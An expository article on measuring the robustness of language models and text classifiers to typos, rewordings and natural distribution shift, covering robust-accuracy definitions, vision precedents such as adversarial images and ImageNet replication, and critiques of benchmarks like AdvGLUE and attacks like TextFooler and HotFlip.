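# Robustness of Language Models to Prompt Changes and Natural Distribution Shift: Definitions, Metrics and the Comparison with Vision

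## What does it mean for a language model to be robust?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers build one by fitting a large number of parameters to a large body of writing, and people use it to sort customer reviews, answer questions, translate or write code. Robustness is the model's ability to keep answering correctly when its input changes in ways that should not affect its accuracy, such as a typo, a reworded instruction or a customer writing in another dialect. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer vision, where researchers discovered around 2013 that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make an image classifier name the wrong object.

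Some recent authors define robustness much more broadly. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, include factuality, safety and fairness in their working definition, and they count the lack of a standard definition among the obstacles to comparing studies. The narrower question of whether the answer is still right has the advantage that it can be answered with a number.

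### Robust accuracy

Most versions of that number fit a scheme that Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, set out for natural language processing (NLP). Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. Developers train a model $f$ on pairs $(x, y)$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which here just means the source of the examples, with its own mix of topics, writers and habits. Testers then run $f$ on pairs $(x', y')$ from a different distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. The model's robust accuracy is

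$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim \mathcal{D}'}[f(x')=y'],$$

the expected share of cases from $\mathcal{D}'$ in which the output matches the correct answer. Put $\mathcal{D}$ in place of $\mathcal{D}'$ and the formula gives ordinary accuracy. Data from $\mathcal{D}$ are in-distribution (ID); data from anywhere else are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Take a review of a kettle: "Boils fast and the handle stays cool. Very happy with it." The correct answer is "positive", and $f$ is a classifier whose training data were reviews of household appliances. Nothing in the formula settles what $\mathcal{D}'$ should be, so a robust accuracy of 80% means very little until one knows where the changed reviews came from. The number also mixes robustness with plain skill, because a better classifier tends to score higher on $\mathcal{D}'$ too. (Effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary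 accuracy predicts, corrects for this.)

### Where the changed reviews come from

One way to get $\mathcal{D}'$ is to search for the changes that harm $f$ most, which tests worst-case or adversarial robustness. The tester fixes a permitted set of changes to the kettle review, say one misspelling or one synonym, and a program tries them on $f$ until it finds the most damaging. "Boils rapidly" may leave the output at "positive" while "very hapy" changes it to "negative". The review then counts as a failure, no matter how many other variants $f$ got right. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this robustness as one minus the highest risk that any permitted attack can produce.

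Alternatively, the tester draws changes at random, without looking at $f$, and averages the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave this average-case robustness its usual form for images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Here $c$ is a corruption such as blur or fog, and $C$ is a set of corruptions whose frequencies should approximate those in the real world. For the kettle review, $c$ might be a typo generator that mistypes each key about as often as real typists do. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study the equivalent for prompts, which is random changes in wording that preserve the meaning.

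Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose each of 100 reviews has 20 permitted misspellings, and the classifier misclassifies exactly one of the 20 for every review. Its average-case accuracy is 95% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. Which figure matters depends on whether the writer is trying to fool the classifier. A seller who wants to get abusive reviews past a filter can try all 20 variants, so worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure there, while average-case accuracy better suits ordinary customers, who make typos by accident.

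A random $\mathcal{D}'$ is the same for every model, but a search builds its $\mathcal{D}'$ around the $f$ under test, so two models with worst-case scores of 40% and 50% were usually tested on different inputs. The score also depends on how good the search was. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often broke new defences quickly, so the earlier scores had been too high.

Finally, the tester can leave the kettle review alone and collect reviews by other people. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, does this using Amazon reviews split so that no reviewer appears in both the training and test data. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), the training set holds 245,502 reviews by 1,252 reviewers and the test set holds 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. The subject of the reviews can also shift. *On the Robustness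 of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hotel review sent to a model trained on appliance reviews.

Under natural shift, the same text can come with different labels. When a tester misspells a word in the kettle review, the tester keeps the original label, assuming that the change is label-preserving (the correct answer stays the same). A review by a different customer comes with that customer's own rating, and one customer may write "Does the job" with five stars while another writes it with three. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* finds such differences in rating patterns across the Amazon reviewers. A classifier that receives only the words cannot get both customers right, so some of the accuracy lost under natural shift may be impossible for any model to keep.

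All of these measures compare the model's output with the correct answer. Others compare it with the model's output on the original input. Hendrycks and Dietterich define perturbation robustness as the probability that $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random change to the input. This definition does not use the correct answer $y$, so a classifier that outputs "positive" for every text would score 100%. Stability matters because erratic output undermines users' trust, but it is no substitute for accuracy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, combine accuracy and stability in a single formula, with one weight for errors on the changed input and another for the distance between the two outputs.

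### The background in vision

A digital image is an array of numbers. In an 8-bit image, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255 that gives the brightness of a pixel or of one of its colour channels. This makes a small change easy to define. We add a second array $\delta$ of the same size to the image $x$ and require $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so that no number changes by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 2$, a pixel at 130 must stay between 128 and 132. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1 and write the same limit as 2/255.

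Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the reason for such a bound. An 8-bit image discards every difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer over smaller differences, but classifiers did. Goodfellow et al. computed whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then moved every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that the image format can record, the network GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

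The explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues also accounts for the gap between worst and average cases. Consider a classifier that multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds the results. If the average size of a weight is $m$, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the total by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each change stays invisible. Random changes mostly cancel out. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, with a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, and their network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images. After training on random noise of the same size, the error was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

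Hendrycks and Dietterich write the worst case as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where $b$ is a small limit on the size of $\delta$. Read literally, this formula uses the same $\delta$ for every image. Attacks normally search for a new $\delta$ for each image, so the ChatGPT study by Wang and colleagues takes the worst $\delta$ for each example and then averages over examples.

Most of the vision results that bear on language models come from one dataset, ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Nearly everyone uses the subset made for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The candidate images came from search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one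 showed the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a milder change in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new test set of 10,000 images, later known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo site, uploads from a similar period and the same instructions to the workers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could explain about one point. The models did not seem to have been over-tuned to the old test set either, because the newer models, which had had the most opportunity for that, lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that $\mathcal{D}'$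 differed from $\mathcal{D}$ and that the new images were slightly harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found how this could happen. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones on selection frequency, the share of workers who accept an image as showing the object, but had estimated it from only about ten workers per image. Some images with lower true selection frequencies scored well by chance and were included in the new dataset. When Engstrom and colleagues used 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

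A fall in accuracy from $\mathcal{D}$ to $\mathcal{D}'$ may reflect a brittle model or just harder items. Robust accuracy does not distinguish the two, but a human baseline helps. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new ImageNet images, which suggests that whatever lowered the classifiers' accuracy did not make the images much harder for people.

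Taori and colleagues also drew the usual distinction between natural and synthetic shifts. A shift is natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. This distinction is separate from the one between average-case and worst-case tests. ImageNet-C is synthetic but averages its results. One of the natural tests in Taori and colleagues' collection takes neighbouring frames from a video and scores each classifier on its worst frame. Another, ImageNet-A, consists of ordinary web photographs that one particular network had misclassified. Similarly, the official WILDS ranking for the Amazon reviews uses accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which gives weight to reviewers for whom a model performs badly.

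### From classifiers to prompts

Between 2018 and 2021, most robustness tests for text were run on fine-tuned classifiers, which are pretrained models trained further on labelled examples of one task. Such a classifier takes an item, such as a product review, and outputs one of a fixed set of labels without needing instructions. A prompted model receives the task in words along with the item, so there is more text to vary.

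| Part of the prompt | In the kettle example | A change that should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Decide whether this review is positive or negative." | "Determine if the review below is positive or negative." |
| Template (the fixed wording and layout around each item) | The label "Review:" before the text and "Sentiment:" after it | A line break in place of a space |
| Worked examples | Two other reviews with their correct labels | The same two in reverse order |
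| Item | The kettle review | "handel" for "handle" |

The instruction is often part of the template, so an experiment on prompt wording may vary both together. However, *Brittlebench* (2026), which applies several types of perturbation to current models, reports that the damage depends strongly on which part of the prompt is changed. The older definition does not cover a tester rewording only the instruction, because the reviews still come from the same source and $\mathcal{D}$ is unchanged. Letting $x$ stand for the whole prompt fixes this.

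A harder problem is that outsiders mostly do not know what $\mathcal{D}$ is. Someone who fine-tuned a classifier on appliance reviews could check that the training file contained no hotel reviews. Developers train large language models on enormous collections of web text, books and code, which may already include the test items. The 2023 ChatGPT study ruled out GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, because ChatGPT's training data might include all of it. It instead used product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and a set of medical diagnosis cases, both released in 2022, because ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021. The study called these datasets "out-of-example" and acknowledged the limits of the choice. This caution seems right, because a model that has never processed a given Flipkart review may well have processed millions much like it, in which case the review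 does not come from a new distribution.

It can also be hard to decide whether a prompted model's answer is correct. A classifier's output can be compared directly with $y'$, but a prompted model may reply to the kettle review with "The customer seems pleased, though it is early days", and a script that looks for the word "positive" will mark that wrong. In the ChatGPT study, Wang and colleagues processed some of the models' outputs by hand for this reason. Summaries, advice and other open-ended text may have no single correct $y'$, and the 2021 survey by Wang and colleagues named the lack of a reliable metric for comparing two such texts as a major challenge. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) argues against comparing whole outputs, because a perturbation often affects only some passages of an answer and one overall similarity score can hide that.

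## When does a changed input still call for the same answer?

A tester who misspells a word in the kettle review and keeps the label "positive" assumes that the change preserves either the label or the meaning. Papers on language models often conflate these two assumptions. A change is label-preserving if the correct answer after it, $y'$, is the same as the correct answer before it, $y$. It is semantics-preserving if the changed text $x'$ means the same as the original text $x$. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two in their 2021 survey because the first is a claim about answers and the second is a claim about texts.

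Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. Suppose the tester adds "It took two weeks to arrive" to the kettle review. This changes the text's meaning, but the answer is still "positive" if the task is to decide whether the customer likes the kettle. If the task is to find reviews that mention delivery, the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

An adversarial change to a photograph is usually too small to see, so vision researchers can assume that the correct answer to almost any question about the picture stays the same ($y' = y$). Much of the early work on text adopted the same assumption. But readers can see nearly every change to a text, so testers need some other reason to believe that the answer has not changed.

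### Four kinds of change

Crossing the two definitions gives four cases.

| | The correct answer stays | The correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The meaning stays** | Paraphrase: "Boils fast" becomes "Boils quickly" in a sentiment task | Register: "why" becomes "wherefore" when the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English |
| **The meaning changes** | Distractor: a passage gains a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but is not one | Contrast set: "Very happy with it" becomes "Very unhappy with it" in a sentiment task |

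Adding a distractor to an input can leave the right answer unchanged, though this case is less obvious than paraphrasing, which most people have in mind when they talk about robustness to wording. Jia and Liang (2017) took passages from a reading-comprehension test and added a sentence at the end that shared words with the question but was about something else. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, reuse some of these sentences in a task where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. In one example, the question is on what day the Super Bowl took place, and the sentence gives the date of the "Champ Bowl". The right output is that the sentence doesn't answer the question, but the classifiers they attacked output that it does.

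A contrast set consists of test items edited slightly so that the correct answer changes. In their survey, Wang and colleagues credit the approach to Gardner and colleagues (2020) and to Kaushik and colleagues (2019), who asked people to write counterfactual edits, the smallest changes that would make a different answer correct. Kaushik and colleagues also wanted to train models on pairs of original and edited texts, so that the models would learn which words determine the answer.

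In the remaining case, which is rare, the meaning stays the same but the correct answer changes. The "wherefore" example comes from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Tasks about spelling and grammar also belong here. "She go home early" means the same as "She goes home early", but a program that judges grammar should give different answers for the two. Wang, Xu and colleagues left CoLA, a GLUE task of this kind, out of their benchmark because it had no well-defined automatic attacks. This is unsurprising, since a single typo could change the correct answer. They also did not add distracting text to a task about whether two questions are equivalent, because the extra words might affect the equivalence.

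### Invariance and equivariance

When a change to the input leaves the correct answer the same, the model's output should also stay the same, so that $f(x') = y$. This is called invariance. When the correct answer changes, the output should change with it, so that $f(x') = y'$ and $f(x') \neq y$. This is usually called equivariance, a mathematical term for functions whose output transforms in step with their input. For example, if someone shifts a photograph of a cat ten pixels to the left, a program that outlines the cat should shift the outline ten pixels to the left too. For contrast sets, the term is used more loosely and means only that the model gives the new correct answer.

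A tester who checks only invariance will miss classifiers that keep the same answer when it should change. For example, a classifier might output "positive" whenever a review contains the word "happy". It would get the kettle review right, even after any typo or paraphrase that leaves "happy" alone, but it would also output "positive" for "I would be happy to see the back of it". A contrast set exposes this failure. If each pair contains one positive and one negative review, a classifier whose output never changes gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores zero when a pair counts only if both answers are correct.

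*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tests both invariance and equivariance. For invariance, it makes small changes to the inputs, such as typos and altered capitalisation, and scores each item by the model's worst result across the versions. For equivariance, it uses existing contrast sets, which were available for only two of its tasks, one with yes/no questions and one with film reviews. This imbalance is typical because a script can add typos to any dataset, while someone has to write a contrast set by hand.

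### What a silently changed answer does to the score

Suppose a tester perturbs 1,000 items and keeps the old labels, without anyone noticing that the correct answer to 100 of them has changed. A perfect model gives the new correct answer on those 100 items, but the scoring script marks them all wrong. The model scores 90% and appears to have lost 10 points, although it has made no mistakes.

A worse model can come out ahead. Let a second model make errors on 5% of the 900 sound items, but give the old answer on all 100 faulty ones because its output does not depend on the words that changed. It scores 855 + 100 = 955 out of 1,000, or 95.5%, and so ranks above the perfect model. In general, if $v$ is the share of items whose answer has changed, $a$ the model's accuracy on the others, and $c$ the share of changed items on which the model still gives the old answer, then

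$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-v)\,a + v\,c.$$

For a good model $c$ is close to zero, so faulty items count almost fully against it.

Faulty variants, meaning those whose correct answer has changed, affect worst-case tests more than average-case tests. Suppose each variant of an item independently has a 2% chance of being faulty. A perfect model would then score 98% on an average-case test. If the tester instead tries 20 variants per item and counts the item as a failure when the model gets any of them "wrong", about 33% of items ($1 - 0.98^{20}$) will have at least one faulty variant, and the perfect model will score 67%. Searching for damaging variants has a similar effect, because an attack program keeps the variants that change the model's output, and a faulty variant will change the output of any good model. Faulty items should therefore be more common among successful attacks than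 among random perturbations.

### How often the answer really changes

When Wang, Xu and colleagues built the AdvGLUE benchmark, they checked whether changed inputs still called for the same answer. They applied automatic attacks to items from five GLUE tasks and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label the results. Workers first had to get at least 85% of 20 practice items right. Five workers labelled each changed item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. They report that around 90% of the attack examples were invalid, either because the meaning had changed or because the text misled people too.

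That figure overestimates how many items were invalid, because two automatic filters discarded most of the 90% before any worker saw them. One filter discarded items that did not also cause errors in two other models, which has no bearing on whether an item is valid. The other discarded items in which the attack had altered more than 15% of the words. In the paper's breakdown for five word-level attacks, the workers' votes eliminated between 54% (for sentiment) and 71% (for MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another) of the items that reached them. Most of these were eliminated because the workers disagreed with each other. A clear vote for a different label eliminated between 18% and 31%, depending on the task.

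Some of those eliminations would have happened without any attack. When qualified workers labelled untouched GLUE items, their majority vote matched the official label only 85% to 95% of the time. But the attacks clearly reduced agreement among the workers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for untouched sentiment items and 0.26 for attacked ones. For QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, it fell from 0.68 to 0.11.

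In the sentiment task, the workers' votes eliminated about 22% of the items they reviewed from TextBugger, which introduces typos, and about 63% of those from TextFooler, which swaps words for supposed synonyms. Readers can usually work out the intended word from a misspelling, but they can't tell that a wrong synonym has replaced a different word.

The filtering was not perfect either. One of AdvGLUE's published examples is a pair of questions about learning martial arts, the first originally about starting at 26 and the second about starting at 24. The attack rewrote the first question so that it is also about age 24, but the official label is still "not equivalent". The models' answer, "equivalent", is counted as wrong but looks right.

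Even so, invalid items cannot explain all of the brittleness seen in such tests. On the filtered benchmark, DeBERTa, the best model tested, scored 60.9, against 92.7 on ordinary GLUE. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the researchers kept attacks that had worked on several similar models. The human accuracy they report for comparison, 85% to 92% depending on the task, is also less informative than it seems, because they compared one random worker with the majority after discarding every item on which fewer than four of the five workers had agreed.

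Morris and colleagues tested whether synonym-swapping attacks preserve a text's meaning, rather than its label. They ran two attacks, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, on film and business reviews and asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, both below the threshold of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. Earlier studies had asked people how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues suspected that this question inflated the ratings, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even when they mean different things.

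In one example, a reviewer calls a film "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride". The TextFooler attack changed this to "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. Most readers would probably agree with the classifier that the changed review is negative.

The researchers then raised the similarity that the attack required between swapped words and between whole sentences until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. They also added a grammar checker. Human ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

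The stricter thresholds also rule out many harmless rewordings, so it does not follow that 80% of the original attacks were invalid. The true vulnerability to meaning-preserving synonyms probably lies between the two sets of figures. A change can also alter the meaning of a text and still preserve its label. For example, TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which means something different, but few people would call it a negative review. The low ratings from Morris and colleagues and the lost votes in AdvGLUE therefore measure different faults, and they should not be added together or treated as replications of each other.

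Loose constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm's, but that advantage came from permitting worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

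*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people substituted words under constraints similar to those on the programs, and other crowdworkers judged whether the sentiment had changed and whether the text still sounded natural. The machine-made examples were comparable to the human ones in naturalness and grammaticality, so some of the awkwardness may come from swapping single words rather than from the programs. The paper calls a substitution "label-flipping" if the classifier misclassifies the text afterwards, which people achieved in about half of the cases. Here "label" means the model's output, and the correct answer is supposed to stay the same.

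### Claims about meaning, checks on answers

AdvGLUE treated a matching majority label as evidence that an attack had preserved the semantic content. A match is evidence only that the correct label is unchanged, since the kettle review would also pass this check with the added sentence about delivery, which changes its content. The same error occurs in more recent work on prompted models.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on questions that another language model had rewritten with synonyms. They describe the rewritten items as "truth-conditionally equivalent", meaning true in exactly the same circumstances as the originals. One of their examples is a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The rewrite changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the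 established name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed the wrong option "Expectancy-value", which is also the name of a theory, to "Anticipation-benefit".

Option D is still the best answer, so the change is label-preserving, but it is hardly semantics-preserving because the new phrases no longer name the theories. A student who knew the textbook well might hesitate over the reworded item. The rewriting model had instructions to keep domain-specific terms, but it did not do so here. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the researchers kept the answer string intact in the passage. This means answers can still be scored against that string, but it does not show that the passage and question kept their meaning.

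Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten items, so we don't know how many resemble the Maslow question. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.7 points on average after the synonym rewriting, and by 1.6 points after changes to sentence structure that kept the same words. The paper concludes that models are more sensitive to vocabulary than to syntax, which may well be true. But swapping words is also more likely to replace a technical term with one that means something else, and any accuracy lost this way is included in the 7.7-point drop.

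### Translation, where there is no label to keep

In translation, changing the source sentence may also change the correct translation, and nobody has written the new one. The tester can only compare the output with the old reference translation, which is fair only if the source still means the same. Testers therefore have to check that the change preserves the source's meaning, whereas for a classifier they check that the label is still correct.

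Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that a good adversarial example should preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side. Without the first requirement, one could change "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" and count a perfect translation of the new sentence as a failure because it no longer resembles the reference translation.

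To apply the criterion, let $s_{src}$ be the similarity between the original and the changed source sentence, from 0 to 1. Let $s_{tgt}$ be the similarity between a translation and the reference $y$, and write $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ for the model's translations before and after the change. The damage to the translation is the relative drop

$$d_{tgt} = 1 - \frac{s_{tgt}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{tgt}(y, y_M)},$$

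or zero if the translation has not got worse. An attack succeeds if $s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1$, which means that it has destroyed more of the meaning in the translation than in the source. Suppose the similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.30, so that $d_{tgt} = 0.5$. With a source similarity of 0.85 the total is 1.35 and the attack counts. With a source similarity of 0.40 the total is 0.90, and the attack has mostly just changed the sentence. The researchers use the relative drop because some language pairs are easier than others and start from higher scores.

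Michel and colleagues proposed that people rate pairs of sentences from 0, for completely different or meaningless sentences, to 5, for well-formed sentences with essentially the same meaning. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, they used 900 rated French pairs to choose an automatic metric, which was based on shared character sequences. They compared three attacks, which replaced words freely, replaced them with near neighbours, or swapped letters inside them. For one model translating from Czech, free replacement scored about 0.96 and letter swapping about 1.07. Only letter swapping stayed above 1 throughout, although a metric based on shared characters may favour it somewhat.

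Training on faulty examples also harms models. Michel and colleagues trained translation models entirely on perturbed sentences paired with the original translations. Quality on ordinary French text fell from 55.7 to 53.4 on their measure when the perturbations replaced words freely, but only to 55.6 when they swapped letters. They attributed the loss to training pairs whose translation no longer matched the source. Morris and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in sentiment classification, where adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly reduced accuracy and adding the stricter attack's examples did not.

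### Semantic robustness

All of these checks treat robustness as invariance and test only whether a perturbation should leave the answer unchanged. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that invariance is the wrong goal for language. Researchers had borrowed from vision the idea that a model is robust if its output stays constant throughout a small neighbourhood of the input, where the neighbours are texts with a few substituted words or nearby points in embedding space. They think that such a neighbourhood leaves out too much, since a model may be robust around "the movie was good", correctly handling "the film was nice", and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". They also think it can include too much. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours, and a model that gives the same output for both is useless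 for sentiment analysis.

Their alternative starts from a linguistic rule $R$, such as "negate the sentence", that turns a text $s$ into a set of new texts. The new texts must still be sensible inputs for the task, but they may have a different correct answer. If the model's performance is $p$ on the task and $p'$ on the new texts, it is semantically robust to the rule, within a tolerance $\tau$, when

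$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim R(s)}[p'] \geq p - \tau.$$

Semantic robustness in this sense requires a model's performance to hold up when the input changes, even if the correct answer changes too. If a model classifies 90% of ordinary reviews correctly and the tolerance is 5 points, it must classify at least 85% of the negated reviews correctly. The definition covers both invariance and equivariance. Its name can be confusing because it has little to do with semantics-preserving changes, and negation reverses the meaning.

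To test the idea, the researchers wrote templates for three phenomena: simple negation, mixed sentiment (the film is bad "despite" good acting) and sarcasm. They trained 20 small networks of each of four types on film reviews. The networks classified about 90% of ordinary reviews correctly, but averaged between 40% and 48% on negation, which is worse than guessing, and between 47% and 56% on mixed sentiment and sarcasm.

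Networks trained to be robust in the classical sense mostly did no better. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained two of the four network types with a method that bounds how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. For one type, accuracy on mixed sentiment fell from 47% to below 30%. For the other, accuracy on negation rose from 38% to nearly 50%, which is chance level. BERT, a much larger model pretrained on general text, did far better without any robust training, scoring about 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was roughly 90%, about the same as the other networks'.

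These results support the claim that a model can be invariant to small word changes without understanding negation. However, they come from networks with about 40,000 parameters, and BERT's scores suggest that a lack of pretraining caused a good part of the problem. Semantic robustness is also hard to distinguish from ordinary skill at the task. A model that fails on sarcastic reviews may just be bad at sarcasm, and it is unclear what calling this a lack of robustness adds.

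This approach still requires someone to check the labels. Its definition assumes an ideal judge who always knows the right answer and rejects unsuitable texts, but in practice people or the template writer must do this. One template produces sentences like "A very boring plot for a very nice movie", officially labelled "positive", and some readers would surely disagree. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested BERT on sentences that other researchers had collected for the same phenomena, it scored 86% on negation, 60% on mixed sentiment and 71% on sarcasm. Compared with its template scores, BERT did better on negation and worse on the other two, with differences of 6 to 13 points.

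## Why is a small change harder to define for text than for images?

A change to an image can be defined as small if no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but no such number exists for text. Replacing one letter turns "The kettle is now safe to touch" into "The kettle is not safe to touch", while a writer can reword a whole review without changing its meaning. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, traces the problem to the lack of any standard distance between two sentences. Without one, it is also unclear how far apart two collections of text are, which affects the study of natural shift.

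The 2021 survey by Wang and colleagues lists three differences between vision and language. First, it treats pixels as continuous and text as discrete. Second, attacks on images can be invisible, whereas readers can see attacks on text. Third, two sets of images draw on the same range of pixel values, whereas two sets of texts may have different vocabularies, though this difference has largely disappeared. The first difference best explains why a small change is harder to define for text, even though pixels are not really continuous.

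### One step on an image, and the same step on a word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each numbered in a fixed list. Pixel values in a digital image are whole numbers too, but a pixel at 130 looks almost the same as one at 131. Token numbers are arbitrary, so token 130 might be "kettle" and token 131 a comma, and the difference between two token numbers doesn't measure how much the text has changed.

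Attacks on images depend on this smoothness. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote their one-step attack as

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and the sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative.

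A toy classifier multiplies four pixel values by the weights $(2, -1, 0.5, -1.5)$ and adds up the results. A positive total means "7" and a negative one means "3". The image $(0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5)$ is a 7 and scores 0.45, so the classifier labels it correctly. To raise the loss, an attack darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, each by $\epsilon = 0.1$. The image becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6)$, which scores −0.05, so the output is now "3".

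An 8-bit file cannot store 0.7 exactly, but rounding every pixel to the nearest of the 256 levels changes this score by at most 0.01, so the attack still works. For a classifier this simple, the step is also the worst change the limit allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

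The same formula works on text only after the model has turned each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they have two, with "happy" at $(0.8, 0.3)$, "pleased" at $(0.9, 0.4)$ and "unhappy" at $(0.5, -0.1)$, and that larger numbers make the output "positive" more likely. A step of 0.1 against the correct answer moves "happy" to $(0.7, 0.2)$. No word has that embedding, so nobody can type a review that produces it, and rounding to the nearest word gives "happy" again. A step of 0.25 moves it to $(0.55, 0.05)$, where the nearest word is "unhappy", which changes the correct answer.

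These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), the nearest token to a moved embedding can be far from the original and will probably mean something different. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) partly addressed this by restricting the steps to directions that lead from the current word towards other existing words. The result still usually lies between words, but a person can read it as a partial substitution.

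La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that a vocabulary is finite, while the space around each embedding contains infinitely many points, almost none of which correspond to a word. This also matters for defining robustness. A model that gives the right answer at every point in a region gives the right answer for every word in it, but a model could handle every permitted substitution correctly and still fail the continuous test at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

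### HotFlip and TextFooler

Early attacks on text classifiers got around the problem by searching over substitutions. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient but used it to rank swaps of one character for another. They represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ moves the 1, and the estimated change in the loss is

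$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position, so the program doesn't have to run the model separately for each swap. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a swap is a large change.

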